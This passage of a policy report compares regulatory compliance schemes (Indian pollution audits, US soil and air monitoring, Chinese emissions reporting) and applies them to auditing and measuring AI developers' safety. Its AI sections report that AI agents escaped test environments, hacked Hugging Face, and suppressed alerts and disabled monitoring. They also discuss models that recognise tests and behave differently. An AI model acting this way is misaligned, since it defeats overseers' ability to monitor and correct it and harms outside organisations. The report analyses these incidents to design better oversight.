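The same researchers also tested a simpler remedy in Gujarat, where the regulator roughly doubled its own inspections at a random group of factories. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance rose only slightly compared with factories that had the usual number of inspections.

Factories could have cut their pollution if they had wanted to. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that most had installed the required equipment and that it worked well when they ran it. After the extra visits, some factories that would have been just over the limit moved just below it, but few others changed.

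The extra visits achieved so little because most of them went to factories that the regulator wouldn't have punished anyway. The regulator penalised only extreme polluters, sometimes by shutting them down, and it already had a fair idea of who they were. Half of all factories had less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could have ten. Ordinary violators faced almost no penalty, so doubling their chance of a visit barely raised the penalty they could expect.

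Using a model based on the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times more than the same number chosen at random would have. This supports letting experienced officials choose which firms to inspect, at least where they know the firms and aren't taking bribes. But even these officials knew little about most factories. They had to judge a year's pollution from a couple of visits of about half an hour each.

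The audit reform may have worked better than the extra visits because it gave the regulator more reliable readings from factories it was willing to punish. The researchers also recommend sensors that measure emissions continuously, and milder but more certain penalties. But Indian pollution limits refer to measurements that an inspector takes in person, so officials might be unable to punish a factory on sensor evidence until legislators change the rules.

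### Choosing which firms to inspect

Random visits reduced pollution less than targeted ones, but a regulator still needs some random visits to estimate how many firms break the rules, as with the American wetland checks. It can plan its visits both to reduce pollution and to make this estimate.

Suppose a regulator covers 1,000 firms and can make 100 visits. It has identified 200 firms as high-risk from past violations and complaints. The regulator doesn't know that 40 percent of these firms are violating the rules, as are 5 percent of the other 800. That makes 120 violators, or 12 percent of all firms.

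| How officials use 100 visits | Violators they can expect to find | What they learn about the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from all firms at random | 12 | About 12%, with a typical error of 3 points |
| Visit only high-risk firms | 40 | Nothing about the other 800 firms |
| Visit 60 high-risk firms and 40 others, choosing at random within each group | 26 | About 12%, with a typical error of 3 points |

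By splitting its visits, the regulator finds more than twice as many violators as it would by visiting firms at random, and its estimate of the overall violation rate is just as precise. But it has to weight the results by the size of each group. High-risk firms make up 20 percent of the total, so the estimate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 percent. If officials reported the unweighted result, 26 violations in 100 visits, their figure would be more than twice the true rate.

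The Norwegian agency used a version of this method, drawing more firms from the groups it considered most harmful. The method works only if officials have a complete list of the firms in each group and choose from it at random, instead of picking the firms that are easiest to reach.

Random visits to supposedly low-risk firms also test the regulator's criteria for risk. If inspectors found violations at 30 percent of these firms, the regulator would know that its criteria were poor. And if nobody visited this group, firms that discovered they were in it would have no reason to worry about an inspection.

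The precision of a random sample depends mainly on the number of visits, and hardly at all on the number of firms. A hundred random visits could give a useful estimate of the violation rate among 1,000 firms or 100,000, but each of the 100,000 firms would have only a 0.1 percent chance of a visit. A regulator can therefore measure violations quite well with a sample far too small to deter them.

### Firms that keep their promises

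Inspectors could also make fewer visits to firms that promise to police themselves, if they can tell which promises are sincere. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when such promises led to real changes at American factories covered by the Clean Air Act. Factories were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the factories had promised without being explicitly threatened with sanctions. Factories with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep theirs.

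A manager who promises to set up internal audits because an official has threatened a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Close surveillance makes it harder to neglect the promise unnoticed, and regulators can reassure the firm that its competitors aren't saving money by cheating if they watch them too. But regulators don't choose which firms to threaten at random. If they mostly threaten firms they already distrust, some promises may be broken because of the kind of firm involved rather than because of the threat.

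Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a firm's own sense of what is right but can't replace traditional enforcement. Regulators therefore have reason to return and check whether a firm kept a promise it made during an investigation.

### Who will audit AI developers

SB 53 requires AI developers to follow their safety frameworks but doesn't require anyone to check that they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the state will have to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions, and so may enforce the act only in fairly egregious cases.

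Illinois will go further with annual independent audits from 2028. Calling an auditor independent doesn't guarantee much, since Gujarat's auditors were also outside firms with official certificates. It matters more who chooses the auditor, who pays and who checks the auditor's work.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require AI companies to be audited. Under AB 1405, auditors who assess whether an AI company's internal controls satisfy state law must register with the state's Government Operations Agency, and from 2029 nobody in California may sell such an audit without registering. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, called independent verification organisations, for auditors who can show expertise in AI risk.

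On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on advanced AI. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results. According to the National Law Review, the accord isn't legally binding, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits.

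| Arrangement | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the audit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's ordinary system | Yes | The factory | Pollution against a legal limit |
| Gujarat's reformed system | Yes | Random assignment, paid from a pool | Pollution against a legal limit |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | The developer chooses a registered auditor and presumably pays | Controls needed to comply with state law, and whether the company kept to its own safety standards |
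| White House accord | No | The developer chooses and presumably pays | Whether controls and monitoring work as the company intended |

California's rules on independence are stricter than Gujarat's in some respects. Mondaq reports that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and the agency can remove them from the register for violations.

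These rules deal with auditors who have an unusual tie to their client, but not with the ordinary wish to be hired again. California's rule presumably allows the audit fee, because if the fee itself counted as an interest that impairs objectivity, no developer could pay its own auditor. SB 813 may also give developers a new reason to look for a lenient auditor. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, the fact that the company had an audit is relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

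Random rechecks of audits, the most useful part of the Gujarat reform, might also be the easiest to add. Since auditors must keep their files, the agency could choose some audits at random each year and have another qualified team repeat part of the work. A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model, but the second team could still rerun a test or look for the records behind a claim. There are so few large developers that officials can examine all of them and draw random samples of model releases, test results and incident logs.

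Governor Newsom may want to go further. Nine days after he signed the two laws, he ordered state officials to work with experts on stronger measures, according to Mondaq. These include placing independent verifiers inside the leading AI companies to check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and extending incident reports to cover loss of control. The recommendations were due on 16 November 2026.

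### Finding an auditor with the right skills

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of firm that could carry out such reviews. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews and protecting confidential information, but know little about advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had not carried out this kind of review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm and an evaluator could work together, although this would cost more to arrange and might blur who is responsible for the conclusions.

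The market also makes independence difficult, because an auditor with few possible clients can't easily afford to lose one. A small auditor may depend on a single developer for much of its income. An evaluator that a developer already pays to test its models has a further reason to stay on good terms with that developer. But companies often want an auditor with a strong reputation, because outsiders won't believe a favourable report from anyone else, and a large accounting firm would risk its other business by signing a false report.

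The auditor also needs access to the right information. Homewood and colleagues describe reviews ranging from a minimal one, based only on public documents and organisation charts, to the most thorough, in which reviewers would also see internal reports, interview staff, and examine monitoring systems and code. The minimal review could establish that a safety committee exists, but not whether anyone listens to it.

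Interviews help fill this gap, since employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. But they may stay silent because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or own shares that would lose value. Private interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers reduce some of these fears.

Giving reviewers more access increases the risk that they will leak details of a company's security or that hackers will steal those details from them. Companies can limit this risk by making reviewers read sensitive files in a secure room and recording which files they open. A company could also use security as an excuse to withhold embarrassing documents, so the reviewer's report should list what the company refused to show.

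### Keeping a promise and making a good one

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. In Gujarat, the law set a limit for each pollutant, so auditors didn't face this choice. An AI developer sets most of its own limits, so even an honest compliance review could give a clean report to a company that had promised very little.

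The California and White House arrangements both focus on compliance. The accord comes slightly closer to checking adequacy, because an auditor who asks whether monitoring works as intended might test whether it catches a forbidden action. But the company still decides what the monitoring is meant to catch.

Vague promises are hard to check, even in a compliance review. If a company promises to reduce risk "sufficiently", the auditor can check little more than whether someone at the company decided that the reduction was sufficient. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of such promises could become box-ticking.

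One of their remedies is to translate the framework into a list of specific controls before the review and check each one. Another is to require the auditor to name every clause that was too vague to test. This would cost almost nothing, and it would embarrass a company that left the same clause unchanged year after year. Developers might respond by deleting vague promises instead of making them precise, but the law requires them to publish and justify such changes.

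Adequacy reviews would address the larger problem, but the reviewer would need a standard to judge against. Without one, two competent auditors could disagree about the same framework, and developers would hire the more lenient one. If the auditor set the standard, a private firm would in effect decide how much risk the public should accept. It therefore makes sense to begin with compliance reviews while a public body works on the standard, as long as nobody mistakes a clean compliance report for proof that a model is safe.

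### What a $1 million penalty can deter

Audits change conduct only if a bad result has consequences for the firm. SB 53 limits the civil penalty to $1 million per violation. For a developer just above the act's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, that is about 18 hours of revenue.

It is far less for the leading developers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $1 million every eight minutes.

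A $1 million penalty also looks small relative to Anthropic's losses. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, which might make a fine harder to pay than its revenue suggests, but $1 million would have increased that loss by less than 0.2 percent.

It is better to compare the penalty with what a developer gains by breaking the rule. Suppose skipping a promised safeguard lets a developer release a model a week earlier and earn an extra $50 million in profit. Even if the state were certain to find out, it would have to prove 50 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel the gain. If the chance of being caught were 20 percent, it would have to prove 250 violations for the expected penalty to do the same.

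The maximum penalty therefore depends heavily on how courts count violations. A developer that ran a model for 100 days without a safeguard required by its framework would face a maximum of $1 million if a court counted this as one violation, and $100 million if it counted each day separately.

A small fine can still matter if it comes with a public finding that the company broke its word. Customers might leave, safety staff might resign, and people suing over an accident could cite the finding. The state may also be more willing to impose a modest penalty than a ruinous one, and Gujarat's experience suggests that rare, severe penalties have little effect on ordinary violators. SB 53's penalties may therefore have some effect, but that depends on other people reacting to a violation, and a developer with few serious competitors may not lose many customers.

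Regulators elsewhere rely on more than fines. In the year before the Gujarat audit experiment, about 10 percent of the factories studied had their water or electricity cut off at least once, and the threat of disconnection probably gave factories a reason to worry about honest audits. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be a court order to stop or change what it is doing.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

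California asked for such an order on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public, and violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices.

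Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, that it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents were escaping from the test environment before the attack, and that its safety assurances were deceptive. He describes the break-in as one of 80 known incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office served the company with a subpoena in September and says OpenAI still hasn't answered detailed questions about other incidents.

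California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from conduct the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fines. But the profits could be hard to calculate, because the state would have to show how much OpenAI earned by testing models unsafely, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models in the incident.

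OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would continue to work with the attorney general's office. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the allegations were unproven.

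None of the three news reports mentions SB 53 as a basis for the lawsuit. A state official had already said that the break-in fell below the act's reporting threshold, although the state could still have accused OpenAI of breaking its framework or making false statements about it. Under the older laws, the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a particular clause in a document OpenAI wrote, and it can ask for more than $1 million per violation.

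The nuisance claim may also lead the court to consider whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, a question that SB 53 leaves largely to the developer. A ruling could give other developers some idea of the minimum the law requires. But it could take years, and a judge deciding a case about one incident is poorly placed to write a general standard for testing AI models.

The lawsuit could also affect what developers are willing to disclose. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's announcement in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If developers expect the state to use such announcements against them, they may publish fewer. The state can't promise to ignore what a company admits, because then any company could escape responsibility by confessing. It could instead follow Kaplow and Shavell and seek smaller penalties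 for problems that developers report themselves.

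## Measuring whether the goal is being met

More self-reported violations, audits and penalties would change a regulator's official figures without necessarily reducing harm. Regulators can most easily count certificates filed and violations found. The number of certificates shows only what firms were willing to sign, and the number of violations found depends on how hard inspectors looked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms break a rule, and inspectors visit 100 firms at random and find about 10 violators. A year later, only 80 firms break the rule, but inspectors visit 200 at random and find about 16 violators. Recorded violations have risen by about 60 percent, even though 20 percent fewer firms are breaking the rule.

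To judge whether the law works, officials need a record of the outcome that doesn't come from the firm, such as the soil lost from a field or the sulphur in the air. They also need an estimate of what the outcome would have been without the law. The difference between the two is the law's additional effect. The estimate that greening changed practice on about 5 percent of EU farmland was an attempt to measure this effect, but it covered changes in farming, not their effect on soil or wildlife.

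### Soil erosion on American farms

Erosion on American cropland fell from 2.9 billion tons a year in 1982 to 1.8 billion in 1997. The fall may be partly due to the rule that farmers with highly erodible land had to have a conservation plan by 1990 and carry it out fully by 1995. But farmers everywhere were also starting to plough less, and the government was paying some of them to take land out of production. The land retired by 1997 accounted for about 400 million tons of the erosion in 1982.

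Claassen, Bowman and colleagues (2017), in *Conservation Compliance*, tried to separate the rule's effect from these other changes. They used the National Resources Inventory, a government survey of more than 800,000 points of land, with data at five-year intervals. The results don't depend on what farmers certified, because surveyors use site visits, aerial photographs, official records and interviews, and include land whose owners take no part in federal farm programmes.

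The way officials apply the rule provided a comparison group. They treat a whole field as highly erodible if at least a third of it, or at least 50 acres, has highly erodible soil. A steep patch that makes up half of a small field therefore comes under the rule, while an identical patch that makes up a quarter of another small field does not. In 2012, about 60 million acres of highly erodible cropland were in fields under the rule, and about 23 million were in fields outside it.

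| Cropland highly erodible by water | Fall in yearly erosion per acre, 1982–1997 | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|
| In fields under the rule | 6.6 tons | 39% |
| In other fields | 3.9 tons | 24% |
| Difference | 2.7 tons | |

The first estimate of the additional effect is 2.7 tons per acre. That is about 41 percent of the improvement on land under the rule, where erosion fell from 16.9 to 10.3 tons per acre. An official who compared only those two numbers would have credited the rule with more than twice its estimated effect.

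The figures come from a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once, using about 105,500 survey points that farmers had cropped continuously from 1982 to 2012 and that were eligible for the main farm payments. The model adjusted for region, farm size, soil quality, slope and natural erodibility, and estimated erosion separately for each survey year and each type of land. Subtracting the fall in erosion on one type of land from the fall on the other removes the effect of anything that reduced erosion equally on both, such as cheaper equipment for planting without ploughing.

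The model's yearly estimates also fit the rule's timetable. The estimated difference was about half a ton in 1987, before farmers needed plans for existing cropland. It grew to about 1.4 tons in 1992 and 2.7 tons in 1997.

The results for wind erosion were less clear. Erosion fell by 3.2 tons per acre on land under the rule and by 2.3 tons on similar land outside it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

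### How far to trust the 2.7 tons

The survey's erosion figures come from standard formulas that use information such as soil, slope, rainfall and how the farmer works the land. Nobody measured the soil leaving these fields. If a formula exaggerates the benefit of a practice the rule encouraged, the estimated effect of the rule will be too large.

The land under the rule was also already more vulnerable. Its average score on the index of water erodibility was about 19, compared with 14 for the other highly erodible land, so the same change in farming might save more soil there. The model adjusts for the effect of erodibility on the amount of erosion, but not on how quickly erosion fell. As a rough check, if erosion on land under the rule had fallen by the same 24 percent as elsewhere, it would have fallen by 4.1 tons, leaving 2.5 tons of the actual drop that could be due to the rule.

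A harder problem is that the only survey before the 1985 law was in 1982, so researchers can't check whether erosion was already falling faster on the land that later came under the rule. The small difference in 1987 is mildly reassuring, but surveyors covered only some of the points that year.

The estimate could also be too low. A farmer who bought new equipment for a field under the rule would probably use it on other fields too, so the rule probably caused part of the 3.9-ton fall on fields it didn't cover. The comparison also leaves out land that farmers left unploughed to avoid losing their payments. Claassen and colleagues estimated in 2004 that without the rules, farmers could have profitably cultivated another 7 to 14 million acres of highly erodible land when market conditions were good.

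Another possibility is that the rule only hurried farmers into changes they would have made later anyway. If so, erosion on the other land should later have fallen to the same level. The model's estimates imply that the difference was still about 2.2 tons in 2012, so the gap had narrowed little, if at all.

Claassen and colleagues found no significant change in erosion on either type of land between 1997 and 2012, so the earlier gains lasted but did not grow. The rule gave farmers little reason to reduce erosion further, because its requirements stayed the same for most land already in production. Farmers could keep a plan written before 1996 and pass it on to the next owner, even if it fell short of the standard for new plans. A count of signed certificates would not have shown that progress had stopped.

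### Why erosion fell despite few checks

In this scheme, farmers certified their own compliance, inspectors checked only about 1 percent of the land each year, and officials waived many of the penalties. Erosion still fell more than it would have without the scheme, so a scheme with these features can achieve more than compliance on paper.

Claassen and colleagues explain this by comparing what farmers could lose with what compliance cost them. A farmer who violates the rules on one field can lose federal benefits for the whole farm. In *Conservation Compliance in the Crop Insurance Era*, Claassen and Bowman (2017) divide the benefits at risk by the cost of complying, and say compliance is profitable when the ratio is above one. If a farm receives $40,000 a year in benefits and the required practices cost $1,500, the ratio is about 27.

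The ratio leaves out the chance of being caught. With a 1 percent chance of a check, the same farmer would expect to lose only $400 by ignoring the plan, even if inspectors noticed every violation and officials never granted a waiver. That is less than the $1,500 cost of compliance, so large benefits can't be the whole explanation unless farmers were especially afraid of losing them or overestimated the risk of being caught. Claassen and colleagues cite a 1997 study of Corn Belt farmers in which those who thought detection unlikely were less likely to comply.

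Low costs probably mattered too. Officials relaxed the original erosion targets where meeting them would have forced land out of production. About half of the first plans included at least one of three practices: rotating crops, leaving crop residue on the soil, and tilling less. These practices may have increased profits on some farms, in which case the farmer needed little encouragement to try them.

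Some direct evidence suggests that the payments mattered. The 2004 study found that erosion on highly erodible land had fallen by a larger percentage on farms that received government payments than on farms that didn't. But the 2017 study had no data on each farm's compliance costs and did not test whether erosion fell most where the benefits were largest relative to those costs.

The incentive to comply also varied widely between farms. Assuming crop prices like those of 2010, Claassen and colleagues estimated that benefits under the 2014 farm law clearly exceeded compliance costs for 27 percent of the cropland under the rule. Another 10 percent belonged to farms that received no benefits and so had none to lose.

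### Cleaner air on monitoring days

The soil survey produces statistics, so farmers have little to gain by distorting it. People have much more reason to influence a measurement that can lead to penalties.

Under the US Clean Air Act, a county whose air contains too many fine particles faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for highways. Many monitoring stations collect particles on only one day in six, because staff have to change the filters and send them to a laboratory. The EPA publishes the sampling schedule in advance, so anyone can look up the days on which these stations will collect particles.

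*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite readings to measure particle pollution on the five days in six when air monitors were off. Around 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013, pollution was 1.6 percent higher on those days than on days when the monitors ran. That gap is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent cause. Zou found no such pattern where nobody had a reason to create it, either around stations that monitored every day or around stations that followed the six-day calendar for pollutants without a legal limit. When a six-day station closed, the pattern disappeared, mainly because the air became dirtier on what had been monitoring days.

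The difference between monitored and unmonitored days averaged 1.6 percent, but it was largest where it could affect a legal decision. It exceeded 7 percent when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Suppose a county monitors one day in six, records 14.5 micrograms on those days, and has air that is 7 percent dirtier on the other five. Its true average is about 15.3, so it breaks the limit but officially complies.

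Local governments seem to have contributed to the difference. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and Zou found that they were 10 percent more likely to do so on a monitoring day. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so it can't explain the whole difference. Large differences were also more common in counties with many wood-products factories, which often run well below capacity and could more easily reduce production for a day.

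Randomizing the monitoring days may not solve the problem, because staff need notice to change the filters and local officials who know the dates could pass them on. More frequent monitoring may be more practical. At stations that monitored every third day, the difference was less than 0.3 percent and could have been due to chance. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per station, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day, according to EPA figures from 1993. Automatic instruments that run continuously avoid the scheduling problem.

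Measuring with instruments doesn't prevent someone from switching them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for shutdowns that looked strategic and found clusters of such monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator should therefore treat missing readings as information and look at when they occur.

### Sulphur readings at Chinese power plants

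Chinese regulators already required continuous monitoring when they tightened the limits on sulphur dioxide from coal power plants in July 2014. Instruments in the chimneys recorded emissions every hour, and the plants uploaded the readings to public websites. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most regions, and to 50 in "key regions" with severe pollution and large populations.

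*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) uses readings reported by 256 plants in four provinces. Average reported SO2 concentrations fell by about 14 percent after the deadline for meeting the tighter standards. To check the reports against satellite data, the researchers chose 35 plants that each had at least half of the power-generating capacity within 35 kilometres, so that pollution from other plants would affect the satellite measurements less.

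| Change at the 35 plants after July 2014 | Regions with the milder new limit | Regions with the strictest new limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the plants | 28% fall | 40% fall |
| Seen by satellite | 19% fall | No fall |

(The study gives these changes in log points. The plants in the strictest regions reported a fall of 0.51 log points, which is about 40 percent.)

The satellite also detects sulphur from other sources, so it should show a smaller fall than the plants reported. In the regions with the milder limit, the satellite and reported falls were almost identical among plants with at least 70 percent of the local capacity. This makes it more likely that the satellite method works and that most plants there reported honestly.

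If the satellite had picked up the same share of the reported improvement in the strictest regions as elsewhere, it would have shown a fall of about 28 percent there. The satellite estimate uses only 190 monthly observations, and its margin of error allows for a real fall of up to about 17 percent. Even so, the plants' reported improvement looks much too large.

Karplus and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. Nearby factories hadn't increased their emissions enough to hide an improvement, and leaving out the winter heating season made no difference. But plants might have moved production to boilers without monitors, so accurate readings could still have given a misleading total for the plant. Some plants in the strictest regions also reported much better compliance after gaps in their data that averaged 19 days. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that staff left out or altered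 inconvenient readings.

Plants had an incentive to misreport because penalties had historically been lower for falsifying data than for exceeding the limit. Many plants in the strictest regions also had old equipment that could not easily meet the new standard. But about half of the plants there reported readings above the limit two years later, so misreporting was far from universal.

Official Chinese pollution figures are sometimes reliable. De Foy, Lu and Streets (2016), in *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals*, compared satellite readings over 18 heavily polluted areas with the government's figures for nitrogen oxides and found good agreement. A regulator can't assume that reported data are false, but it needs a second source to find out which figures are wrong.

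Hiring an outside firm to take the measurements doesn't guarantee independence. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a working paper on Chinese cities, found that air pollution dropped around the time a city signed other contracts with the firm that ran its monitoring stations. The city didn't choose that firm to run the stations, but it could still give it other business.

### What to measure when disasters are rare

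The most important outcome of SB 53 would be fewer AI catastrophes, but a count of catastrophes would provide almost no evidence of whether the law was working. If the chance of one were 10 percent a year, the chance of five years without any would be 59 percent (0.9^5). If the law cut the yearly chance to 5 percent, the chance of five years without any would be 77 percent, so five such years would hardly help anyone distinguish a law that halved the risk from one that did nothing.

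Officials therefore have to measure events that are more common and probably become more frequent as the risk rises. The best candidates are near-misses, safeguard failures, results of independent tests, and reporting delays.

**Near-misses** are events in which a model gets past a control without causing serious harm. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of the models involved had escaped from closed test environments on other occasions without breaking into another company.

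A company that looks harder for near-misses will find more of them, which weakens this measure. Suppose a developer monitors 20 percent of its models' activity and finds 10 near-misses, then monitors 80 percent the next year and finds 24. The count has more than doubled, but the estimated total has fallen from 50 to 30. Developers would therefore have to report how much activity they monitored as well as what they found. If regulators punished a high count, developers would have a reason to monitor less.

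First reports can be incomplete even when a company tries to be open. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) describes how OpenAI found that the July incident had affected more outside organisations and services than it first reported. Regulators should update their counts when a company's investigation ends, or incomplete early reports will make the year look safer than it was.

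An outside team can measure safeguard failures by trying to cause them. It could attack a model's protections and record how often it succeeds, or plant harmless imitations of forbidden behaviour and count how many the developer's monitoring catches. The planted cases also help correct the count of near-misses. If the monitoring catches 80 of 100 planted cases and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real cases in total.

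This calculation assumes that real cases are as easy to notice as planted ones. A model that deliberately hides its actions would be harder to catch, so the true number could be much higher. The success rate of attacks depends on the attackers' skill and time, and a developer could improve its score by hiring a weak team or by blocking only the attacks it expects. A low rate can also still mean many failures. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds and people make a million attempts, 1,000 will succeed.

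Safeguards also differ between testing and public use. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards during the July evaluations. The incident is good evidence about how well OpenAI isolated its tests, but weaker evidence about the protections on the models it sells.

**Independent tests** let someone other than the developer observe the model directly. An evaluator can give each new model the same tasks and compare how often each one helps with dangerous requests or tries to get around its restrictions. But developers may train their models on published tests, and evaluators have to replace tests that become too easy, which makes results from different years hard to compare.

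A more serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, much as American cities had cleaner air on monitoring days. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tests but never in those it recognises. If it recognises half of the tests, it misbehaves 2 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. If it recognises 90 percent, that rate is 10 percent. A model that recognises every test would never misbehave in one, so the tests couldn't show how it behaves at other times.

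More realistic tests would help, but evaluators can't be sure that a model doesn't recognize them as tests. They also need information about how the model behaves outside tests, comparable to Zou's satellite data. A regulator could have an independent team examine a random sample of the model's ordinary work, with protection for customers' privacy, and compare its behavior with its test results. A large difference would be a warning even if the test results were excellent. This comparison would still miss misconduct that the model hides well or that is too rare to appear in the sample.

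**Time from discovery to report** seems simple to measure, since SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days. But the act doesn't define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, recommends that companies work out a definition. The choice can matter a great deal. In this invented example, a developer reports an incident on 20 April:

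| Event | Date | Days until the report |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks out of its test environment | 1 March | 50 |
| Monitoring software raises an alert | 3 March | 48 |
| An employee reads the alert | 20 March | 31 |
| Lawyers confirm that it was a reportable incident | 10 April | 10 |

The developer meets the deadline only if "discovery" is defined as the lawyers' confirmation. Regulators should ask for all four dates, because a long delay before anyone reads an alert is a different problem from a slow legal review. When OpenAI disclosed the earlier escapes, it didn't say when they had happened, so outsiders couldn't calculate any delay.

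A fast report to the state may also come too late for the victim. Hugging Face learned only the following week that OpenAI's models were responsible for the break-in, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face*. Regulators could separately measure how long a company takes to warn the people affected. Neither measure covers incidents that a developer never discovers, so a developer with poor monitoring could have a perfect record of prompt reports.

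### Finding a comparison for AI developers

Even a reliable measure of AI safety would not show whether the law had caused any improvement. The soil study could compare thousands of similar points that the rule did and did not cover. SB 53 covers all the largest American developers, and they generally use the same models and safety teams across the country, so companies in other states are a poor comparison group.

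Officials could instead compare different kinds of conduct within the same companies. Suppose the typical delay in disclosing incidents that the law covers falls from 60 days to 15, while the delay for ordinary software flaws, which the law doesn't cover, falls from 60 to 40. The 25-day difference between the two drops would be a first estimate of the law's additional effect. This estimate would be much less certain than the soil estimate, because there are few incidents and a company that improves one kind of reporting may also improve the other.

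Legislators could also make new duties easier to evaluate by collecting data before those duties take effect. If California decided to require monitoring during training, as OpenAI has proposed, it could first ask developers for a year or two of figures on near-misses and on how much activity they already monitor. Waiting that long would be hard to justify if the danger were urgent, but even a few months of figures would be better than none.

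The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. The law's effect on what officials know may be easier to judge than its effect on catastrophic risk. Officials could record which of the reports they receive contain important information that the company had not already published, and whether anyone acted on it. OpenAI's public announcement of the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't count as an effect of the law, because the state had concluded that the act did not require a report. A confidential report that led officials to warn other developers about a new kind of escape would count, even if no one could tell whether the warning had prevented a disaster.

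## A compliance scheme for AI safety frameworks, worked through

Suppose a state wants AI developers to write and follow safety frameworks, so it passes a law and sets up a small safety office to enforce it. The state, the office, the six developers in this example and all the figures about them are fictional.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Largest training run (operations) | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
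| Alder | $40 billion | 8 × 10^26 | Sells general-purpose models worldwide |
| Birch | $12 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Sells models for writing software |
| Cedar | $900 million | 2 × 10^26 | Sells models to businesses |
| Dogwood | None | 3 × 10^26 | Research laboratory with wealthy investors and no products |
| Elm | $300 million | 6 × 10^25 | Trains efficiently, so its best model matches Cedar's |
| Fir | $2 billion | 1.5 × 10^26 | Mostly releases smaller versions of one large model |

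The legislators can draw on several existing proposals. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend management-based regulation, which they compare to a dog's leash. A leash leaves room to explore, but it protects people only while someone holds the other end. They think fixed rules suit AI badly because it has too many uses and changes too quickly for a regulator to specify the right design in advance.

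*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and moving toward specific rules over time. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says early choices will shape California's approach for years, including choices about the law's coverage, the detail of frameworks and the handling of incident reports.

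The most detailed text is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can more easily show that they comply with the AI Act, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers a strong incentive to sign.

### What every framework must contain

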